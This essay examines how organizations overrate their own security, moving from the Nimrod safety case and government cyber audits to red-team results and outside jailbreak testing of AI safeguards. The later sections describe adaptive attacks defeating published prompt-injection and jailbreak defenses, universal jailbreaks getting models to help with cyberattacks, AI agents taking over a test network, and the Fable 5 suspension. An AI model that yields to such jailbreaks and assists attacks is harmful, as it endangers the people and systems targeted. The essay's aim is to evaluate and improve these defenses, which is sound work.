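On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air pipe. A few years before the fire, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced the Nimrod's safety case, a document meant to show with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Their work should have identified this danger but didn't.

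Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards it had listed still open, and did not make that clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

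An organization that assumes its defenses are good can fill in a security checklist based on that assumption. When the Public Accounts Committee asked whether the head of every British department would know what to do in a cyberattack, Little said she was very confident that they would, partly because she couldn't think of a department without cyber risk on its risk register. A register entry shows that someone has considered the risk, but not that anyone has rehearsed a response. GovAssure had found response planning weak across departments, and few departments had used the NCSC's help to practice. At Australia's Department of Parliamentary Services, the group responsible for coordinating cybersecurity did not meet in the year the auditors examined.

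Many of these raters also had something to lose from a low score. BAE Systems wanted to finish a contract, and MORSECORP needed to keep its military customers. The Attorney-General's Department was responsible for a framework that would have looked weaker if the department had fallen short. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they grade the failures of their own safeguards. Such a conflict can inflate a rating even when nobody lies, because a person who hopes for a good result may stop looking for problems once the evidence seems good enough.

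Hiring an outsider reduces the conflict of interest only if the outsider is free to deliver bad news. QinetiQ was formally independent, but its approval was no safeguard. For 2025–26, GovAssure lets organizations choose either an independent review or a peer review, according to the Government Cyber Unit's *GovAssure newsletters*. A reviewer from another department may understand the practical difficulties better than a consultant, but that reviewer's own department may face a peer review too, which gives both sides a reason to be lenient. The government could check for leniency by having independent assessors also review a sample of the peer-reviewed systems.

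Accident inquiries are better at showing how organizations can come to overrate their defenses than how often they do. Investigators know the outcome when they read the documents, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did to the people who dismissed them. They also rarely examine organizations that had no accident, many of which may also have come to treat odd results as normal and written careless safety cases. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much each habit adds to the risk.

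### How auditors choose what to check

An auditor who checks only organizations that claim to meet a standard can find overrating but never underrating. Suppose 30 of 100 agencies meet a standard, and every agency has a 10% chance of misjudging whether it does. On average, 27 of the agencies that meet the standard and 7 of those that don't will claim to meet it. An auditor who checks those 34 will find that about one claim in five is false and may conclude that agencies tend to overrate themselves, even though agencies that meet the standard are just as likely to misjudge themselves as those that don't. More agencies overrate themselves than underrate themselves (7 against 3) only because more agencies fall short of the standard than meet it.

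In the Australian audit of 18 agencies, four of the five that claimed the required level could not support the claim. An auditor who checked only those five would have missed any agencies that underrated themselves, and the auditors thought that some of the other 13 had met the requirements. If two of them had, then three agencies met the standard and two of those three underrated themselves. Of the 15 that did not meet it, four, or about 27%, overrated themselves. In that case, the agencies that met the standard would have misjudged themselves more often than those that did not, although the groups are far too small to generalize from.

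The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26* covers 27 of the largest government bodies. Large bodies can afford more security specialists, who may rate their defenses more accurately, but they also have more systems to lose track of. Their results may not apply to a small agency, and are even less likely to apply to a private company that has never had to rate itself for a regulator.

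Audits can also overstate security when organizations help choose which systems are assessed. British departments proposed which systems to put through GovAssure, subject to the Government Security Group's agreement. A department that wanted a good result could have proposed its best-maintained systems, in which case government security would be worse than the scheme found.

Auditors could avoid most of these problems by choosing some organizations at random, whatever rating they gave themselves, and publishing both the overratings and the underratings they find. This would add little cost to the Australian pilot because every agency already submits a rating.

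## How often red teams break in, and what that says about an untested defense

A red team's attack can show whether an organization's protections work, which an audit cannot. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on the target and on what the testers count as success. Most organizations have never had such a test, but they can use other organizations' results to estimate how their own defenses would do.

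### Attacks on computer networks

In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of test attacks on two organizations that had requested them. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA got into workstations at both by sending staff deceptive emails. At the government organization, the team then reached sensitive systems. The security staff received alerts but didn't respond, partly because thousands of false alarms obscured the real ones. At the water organization, three people clicked on a malicious link, and the security staff cut off their workstations within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

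The water organization then gave CISA the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, so that the test could continue. The team reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the staff caught it again, close to the industrial equipment. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA therefore counted a "full domain compromise" at both organizations. The water organization got a pass in one headline and was described as fully compromised in the other because the first referred to how well its staff noticed intruders and the second to how far an unnoticed intruder could get.

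These reports don't establish a general break-in rate, because CISA tests only volunteers in this program and publishes few of the results. Volunteers may take security more seriously than most organizations, or they may ask for a test because they are worried. CISA (2023) described an earlier target, a large infrastructure organization, as having "a mature cyber posture". The team gained lasting access and moved between sites, but login checks kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time to carry out its plan for reaching another.

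British regulators run a program called CBEST, in which testers attack financial firms' live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. This count excludes failed tactics and doesn't show how many of the 13 attacks reached their goals, so it isn't a success rate. The firms also rated how well they gather and use information about attackers, and their scores beat their targets in every area, even though the testers were exploiting weak passwords and unpatched systems. The scores may have been accurate, since a firm can follow its attackers closely and still have weak passwords, but a high score is poor evidence that a network is hard to enter.

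The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, mostly describes its results in words rather than numbers. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that DOT&E's red teams found military networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018 than before, but that the office estimated adversaries were improving at least as fast. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple attacks using radio signals had critically disrupted missions.

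Air & Space Forces Magazine reports one count from the office, which found that at least one mission in each of 16 exercises was at high risk from even the least experienced attackers. Because this counts exercises, it doesn't show what share of missions were at high risk. If each exercise covered ten missions and each mission had an independent 25% chance of being at high risk, about 94% of exercises would include at least one high-risk mission.

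### AI agents as attackers

In the Zero Energy runs, the attackers were AI agents, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, notes that it was the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

In an earlier experiment, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a real network of about 8,000 machines at a large university. An agent called ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 18% of its reports were false alarms, and AI agents had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The experiment counted vulnerabilities,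 so it doesn't show how often an agent would have reached something valuable. It also predates the models that broke into Zero Energy.

Human red teams are now adding AI. In November 2026, NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, its exercise in offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). If the attackers in such exercises become more capable, break-in rates could rise even while defenses improve.

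### Airports and nuclear plants

In the best-known red-team result, reported by ABC News in 2015, undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (96%). In one test, an agent set off an alarm, and screeners patted him down but missed the fake bomb taped to his back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team*, the inspector general whose office ran the tests told Congress that the testers had no specialized training. Skilled smugglers might therefore have done at least as well.

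ABC News got the count from officials briefed on a secret report, so outsiders can't check it. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed airport testing in 2019, it left the results out of its public report because they were classified or sensitive. For a later round of tests, Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, give a less precise figure. Their source put the failure rate above 50%, counting faulty equipment and procedures as well as screeners' mistakes. Screening may have improved between the two rounds, or the later tests may have been easier.

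The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes much better figures for staged attacks on US nuclear sites. A mock force tries to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, at 17 power plants and one fuel facility. The NRC judged the defense effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some but not all of the equipment they need.

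Site managers who had been 90% confident of an effective result that year would have been well calibrated. Without the managers' forecasts, nobody can tell whether they rated their defenses accurately, but a high rating would have been reasonable.

### Why the rates differ

| Target | Year | What counts as success for the attacker | Attacker's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, attacked by GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | Taking over the network | 12 of 12 runs |
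| Two organizations tested by CISA | 2026 | Getting into a workstation | 2 of 2 organizations |
| US nuclear sites | 2025 | An ineffective defense | 2 of 33 exercises |
| Infrastructure organization tested by CISA | 2022 | Reaching a sensitive business system | 0 of 2 systems |
| US airport checkpoints | 2017 | Getting past screening | More than half of tests |
| US airport checkpoints | 2015 | Getting past screening | 67 of 70 tests |

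Much of the difference comes from how testers define success. A mock attacker who climbs a nuclear plant's fence but doesn't reach the safety equipment has failed, while an airport tester succeeds as soon as the item is through the checkpoint. CISA's 2022 attack failed by the nuclear standard, but it would have succeeded if the organization had counted any entry as a failure of its defenses.

CISA might also have reached the second sensitive system with another month, and a real intruder may have no deadline.

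Advance warning also affects the results. Airport screeners don't know that a passenger is a tester, whereas a nuclear plant knows about an exercise well in advance. Inspectors first visit to study the defenses and rehearse attacks on a model of the site. According to the NRC, the schedule will leave three weeks between the inspectors' visits from 2027. The plant also provides a separate security force for the exercise so its regular guards can keep protecting the site. A plant could put its best people on that force, though it can't hide a weak layout from inspectors who have walked around the site.

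The attackers also differ in strength. NRC inspectors plan attacks on each plant's likely weak points with help from active-duty special operations troops, but the mock force may use only the equipment and tactics in a threat description that the plant has prepared for. Pentagon red teams have to imitate foreign states with much larger resources than their own. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, which draws on nearly 40 assessments and more than 60 test events in fiscal 2019, warns of a widening gap between those teams and state attackers. A military network that keeps out a Pentagon red team might still fall to a state.

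### Whether exercises improve defenses

Nuclear plants are the best place to look for a benefit from regular practice, because each one faces a staged attack every three years. Their record is good but hasn't visibly improved. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC judged between zero and two exercises ineffective each year, eight in all. Three were in the first four years and five in the last four, too few to show a trend. Practice may keep failures rare, but the plants' armed guards, strict regulation and fixed threat to plan for could also explain the results. Separating these causes would require comparing the plants with similar sites that don't hold exercises, or with their own results from before the exercises began.

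The plants do much worse in an area they have practiced less. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, while the staged attacks produced five. Regular inspections of this kind began only in 2022, and the NRC expects fewer findings as the plants' programs mature. Nearly all the findings were of very low significance, and a finding does not mean that anyone broke in. But a plant's success against a mock assault force is little evidence that it could stop an AI agent from attacking its network.

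Testing doesn't guarantee improvement either. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that despite billions of dollars spent on technology, tests of some airport screening systems had shown "no resulting improvement". Roth (2016) reports in *Frustrated Travelers* that his office had run eight undercover tests of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. He repeatedly blamed human error. A screener who almost never sees a real bomb gets little practice at noticing one. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can rehearse its response as a team, and it must fix any weaknesses the exercise reveals.

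After 2028, the NRC plans to stop running these exercises and instead watch a single exercise that each plant runs itself. The change is part of a wider effort to cut regulatory costs, and the NRC also wants plants to find their own weaknesses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). The group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* describes a similar industry proposal from before the September 11 attacks. Captain Orrik, an NRC official, called that proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Congress made NRC-run exercises a legal requirement in 2005.

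If plants pass more often under the new system, the public won't know whether the defenses got stronger or the tests got easier. The NRC could find out if it kept running its own exercises at a few randomly chosen plants.

### What a passed test is worth

A base rate is how often something happens across comparable cases. Suppose one in ten company networks is robust, meaning it would withstand a certain AI attacker for a month. A company that has never tested its network should start by giving it a 10% chance of being robust.

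The company then runs an in-house test that robust networks pass 95% of the time and weak ones pass 60% of the time. Of 1,000 such companies, 95 of the 100 with robust networks pass, as do 540 of the 900 with weak ones. Since 95 of the 635 networks that pass are robust, passing raises the chance that a network is robust from 10% to 15%.

An outside test that weak networks pass only 10% of the time is worth much more. Now 95 robust networks and 90 weak ones pass, so the chance that a network that passes is robust is 51%. Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

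odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of robust networks / pass rate of weak networks).

The fraction is about 1.6 for the in-house test and 9.5 for the outside test. To improve the in-house test, the company has to make it harder for weak networks to pass. Making it easier for robust networks would barely help, since they already pass 95% of the time.

Five robust networks and 360 weak ones would fail the in-house test, so failing lowers a network's chance of being robust to 1.4%. An organization should therefore take a failure on its own easy test very seriously, even though a pass is only weak evidence of robustness.

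Passing both tests would raise the chance that a network is robust to 63% if the results were independent among robust networks and among weak ones. But if every weak network that passes the outside test would also pass the in-house one, the in-house result adds nothing and the chance stays at about 51%. Repeating an easy test has the same problem, because the test will probably miss the same weakness again.

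The pass rates in this example are invented, and organizations rarely know the real ones. They could estimate these rates by running the in-house test on networks that outsiders have already broken into. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, found deficiencies in how it ran undercover tests, which gave it reason to check its own testing.

The base rate matters too. If three in ten comparable networks were robust, the company's network would have a 40% chance of being robust after passing the in-house test and an 80% chance after passing the outside one. The company may not know whether 10% or 30% is closer to the true rate, but with either figure, a network that passes the in-house test is still more likely to be weak than robust.

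### The inside and outside view

People rarely start from a base rate when they judge their own projects. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone taking the inside view studies the case at hand, imagines how it will unfold and looks for obstacles, while someone taking the outside view first sets those details aside and asks how similar cases turned out.

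Their main example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members estimated they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curriculum projects, how comparable teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. He had known all of this when he made his own forecast, yet it was as optimistic as the others'. The team finished eight years later.

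A security chief takes the inside view when she lists her company's filters, monitoring and backups and imagines each one stopping an intruder. The list may be accurate, but she is only considering attacks she has thought of. To take the outside view, she would first ask how often similar networks have withstood a red team. She could then adjust that base rate for what is unusual about her own network, preferably using tests whose pass rates she knows. If the base rate comes from companies with round-the-clock monitoring, she shouldn't raise it because she has such monitoring too, since that would count the same strength twice.

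The outside view can also lead an organization to underrate its defenses. Red teams may be more likely to test organizations that suspect a problem, and a striking break-in makes a better report than a test in which the defenses held. A company that took its base rate from published break-ins could wrongly conclude that its defenses were hopeless.

### Base rates for a new threat

A common objection to the outside view is that AI attackers are too new to fit any past class of cases. The Zero Energy runs support it. A base rate from the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been zero, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time a few months later. Success rates from human red teams could be too low or too high for AI agents, because the agents are cheaper but easier to notice.

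This objection matters less when attackers exploit old weaknesses, as they did in the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November. A company with poor passwords and late updates can therefore learn a good deal from what human red teams did to similar companies. The objection is stronger for well-defended organizations, because red teams may have failed against them only for lack of time or staff, and AI could remove both limits.

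An organization's own detailed knowledge is not a reliable guide instead, because it also comes mostly from older attacks. Suppose again that one network in ten would withstand the newest model. If 95% of those networks pass a test against an older model, and 90% of the rest pass too, then passing raises the chance that a network would withstand the newest model only from 10% to about 10.5%.

When a reference class fits poorly, a forecaster can use several and give a range. For a hospital facing an AI attacker, these might include hospitals tested by human red teams, staffed networks tested with AI agents, and defenses of any kind in their first test against a much stronger attacker. The forecaster should choose the classes before looking at their success rates, because almost any organization can find a flattering comparison. If the classes give chances of holding out from 5% to 40%, the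 forecast should span that range. A security chief who gives her hospital a 90% chance would then need strong evidence specific to it, such as having passed an outside test that uses a current AI model and that weak hospitals rarely pass.

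## Outside tests of AI companies' safeguards

The developers of a safeguard for an AI model usually publish their own test of it, and outsiders sometimes attack the same safeguard later. As with GovAssure, anyone can then compare the developers' rating with someone else's. Safeguards mostly do worse in the outsiders' tests, sometimes far worse. But the two sides often disagree about what counts as getting past a safeguard. That question became urgent in June 2026, when a US government order took a commercial model offline for 19 days.

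### Twelve defenses tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked 12 recently published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini et al., *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the defenses.

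A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses that add instructions to the model's prompt. Attacks adapted to those defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an online contest the researchers ran, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of the defenses and 178 on the other.

Part of the gap comes from what each side measured. The developers mostly tested their defenses against existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense, assumed a large computing budget, and tested only whether the defense would break. A defense that takes several days of computing to break fails that test, though it might deter most criminals. The researchers also attacked each defense alone, whereas companies usually combine several, so the 90% figure isn't an estimate of how often attacks on commercial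 products succeed.

The developers' figures were probably accurate for the attacks they used. They overrated their defenses only if they expected similar results against attackers who had studied those defenses. But it is hard to see why anyone would offer a near-zero rate as evidence of security without expecting that.

A 2026 study by He and colleagues found a smaller gap. On one model, the most successful fixed attack against each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Some defenses that did well against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. The gap may be smaller than in the earlier study because the fixed attacks already succeeded more than a fifth of the time. The study also used only automated attacks, with no human contestants.

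They then built their own defense. Its average attack success rate against six adaptive attacks was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. Those figures are more credible than most developers' first results because the attacks could adapt. But they are still a self-assessment, and most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke also had very low figures at first.

### Hours of expert work

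Commercial models combine several safeguards, so they should be harder to get past than a single published defense. AISI has been testing leading models since November 2023, often with the companies that make them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, every system its testers attacked had a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

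Every system eventually failed, so AISI compares them by how long its experts needed to break them. Davies gives several examples in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work.

| Comparison | Time for the weaker safeguards | Time for the stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
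| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

AISI's finding that the effort needed differed about 40-fold comes from the first row. That row compares only two systems, and testers broke the first so quickly partly because they already knew of a published weakness that worked. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or slight depending on the systems and subjects measured.

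The third row shows how a company could overrate its product even if it runs its tests correctly. If it mainly tests requests about biological weapons, the subject it has protected best, it will find that the model resists for hours, even though the same model fails within minutes on other harmful requests.

A company can't assume that its most capable model is the hardest to jailbreak. In data from a public contest, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' work on their defenses.

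A successful jailbreak proves that a company overrated its safeguards only if the company expected them to hold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing and risks, calls the company's safeguards "our most robust yet". According to a summary by the security company Penligent, the card also reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and AISI expected to find more. AISI had also broken the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that one jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

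OpenAI's description of the new safeguards as its "most robust yet" could still be accurate, because it only compares them with the company's older ones. Customers who take the phrase to mean "robust" will overrate the safeguards.

Results also depend on the format of the test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 commercial models, first with single requests and then with longer conversations. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single requests and 11.16% in conversations, while the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Testing only single requests would often make a model look safer than it is, though attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations.

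### The price of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures safeguards by what an attacker would have to spend. It used automated tools to run several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions, on subjects including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests on a subject.

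FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The cost was less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, it was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every subject and $24 for one that worked only on cyberattacks.

These figures are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, and FAR.AI deliberately left some known attacks out of the test. While $14,000 is a large sum for an amateur, a criminal group that expected to earn more than that from a single intrusion could easily afford it.

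Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI, whose own test had found no universal jailbreak. The two results are consistent, because the test showed only that the model withstood the attacks FAR.AI ran. But the later finding shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't establish that none exists.

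Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that the test was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. AISI similarly notes that its own measurements show whether a model answers a harmful request, but not whether a novice could use the answer. The $300 figure therefore doesn't measure the cost of producing a working weapon. Shah's objection is weaker against the comparison between models, because FAR.AI used the same measure for all four and the two strongest cost more than 40 times as much to jailbreak as Gemini.

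### How Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations that defend important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Less than three months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts the release with Anthropic's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

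Anthropic launched the new model on June 9 in two versions. Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Fable 5, which had additional safeguards, went to everyone. The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model.

Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, AISI and private companies spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the main tests of its protections against cyberattacks.

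| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 10 days on two approaches | Jailbreaks for a Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
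| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summed up the results as "a handful of successful jailbreaks". None of the jailbreaks was universal. The automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, so the new safeguards were clearly stronger.

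Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), made the evidence from an outside bounty look a little better than it was. It reported that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. Most of those hours were spent attacking an older model with similar safeguards, though readers would naturally assume the target was Fable 5. The system card explains this and also notes that participants couldn't automate their attacks as much as a real attacker could.

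The private contest did target Fable 5, but even if its 2,000 failed attempts were all independent, by the rule of three they would be consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Anthropic was fairly open about the remaining risk. It called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but also wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible and that AISI had made progress toward one. AISI was still testing when the model came out. In the system card, Anthropic also came close to predicting that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

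### The suspension

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon engineers gave the US Commerce Department a report about the model, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). The engineers had found a way past the safeguards that led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

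Within hours, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched the models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with one narrow jailbreak, the leading developers could hardly release any new models.

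Further tests supported the first of these arguments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyze and approve the model.

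### Whether Anthropic overrated its safeguards

Amazon's report didn't contradict Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had said that narrow jailbreaks existed but nobody had found a universal one, and by its account nobody had found one by June 30 either. Its forecast that the classifiers would last several days is harder to assess. Anthropic seems to have meant that they would withstand attempts at a universal jailbreak, because it goes on to describe how it would respond to one. If it meant any jailbreak, AISI had already disproved the forecast within a few hours, and Anthropic published that result in the same document.

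Whether the safeguards were robust enough for release depends on how much risk one is willing to accept, so the claim that they were isn't a forecast. If Anthropic had given a 60% chance of someone reporting a narrow jailbreak within a month and a 5% chance of someone reporting a universal one, the events of June would have been weak evidence of how well it knew its own product.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models showed that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but they didn't show whether the same method could get anything more dangerous out of Fable 5. To find out, testers would have to use the method on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to its most capable models. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested the old and new safeguards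 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from the company whose product was in question, though they are consistent with the government's decision to allow the model back.

The government may have overreacted. It acted within hours and eventually approved the same model with a better classifier. Its order was also an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals. But officials had just received a report about a model whose maker had considered similar abilities too dangerous for general release in April. They could hardly have confirmed in an afternoon that weaker models could do the same. If there was even a small chance of widespread attacks, a short suspension might have been justified. Without the government's analysis, outsiders can't tell how large officials thought that chance was.

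Much of the dispute was about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reports a similar disagreement from the same month, when an AI researcher known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what he said was a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition, Amazon's finding probably wasn't a true jailbreak either, though Anthropic had called it a potential narrow jailbreak.

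"Universal jailbreak" has no agreed meaning. Anthropic's launch announcement defines it as a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, while FAR.AI requires success on only three quarters of the requests in a subject. A method that worked on 80% of them would be universal for FAR.AI but might not be for Anthropic. The term is especially hard to apply in cybersecurity. *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's model, points out that much of the work of defending software is the same as attacking it.

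The evidence that Anthropic overrated Fable 5's safeguards is therefore weak. Anthropic had disclosed most of the relevant weaknesses, and the known failures were of a kind it had predicted. The case is stronger evidence that a company and a government can interpret the same test result in opposite ways if they haven't agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious failure.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

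After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common standard for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the early draft that Anthropic published in July, reviewers score each cyber jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It significantly speeds up even experts |
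| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | One method works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | It is already public |

Reviewers add up the four scores to place the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down a bad result, though a lenient reviewer could still give low scores on the individual criteria.

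The capability gain also depends on when the assessment takes place. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero for capability gain, and so get a low grade overall. That grade may well be correct, but Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, and the scale favors its side.

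When a company grades a jailbreak against what attackers can already get, the grade depends partly on how well other companies protect their models. If attackers can jailbreak one company's model for $58, a jailbreak of an equally capable but better protected model gives them little they didn't already have, so it gets a low grade. That grade correctly measures the additional harm. But if every company grades its failures this way, each can truthfully call its own jailbreaks minor while attackers have several models to choose from.

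Severity grades have also changed what Anthropic claims about its own models. For Fable 5, it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". On the draft scale, that could be true even if someone had found a universal jailbreak, such as one that took specialists months of work and that they kept secret. A customer who treated the two statements as equivalent could therefore overrate the newer model's safeguards.

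### Why companies may not hear about failures

Companies mostly grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages leniency toward their own models, because a company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testers looks bad when one of them jailbreaks it. Both work for organizations involved in AI safety research, and Gleave's organization tests models for developers, so they stand to benefit from more outside testing. But they base much of their argument on the published terms of the companies' programs.

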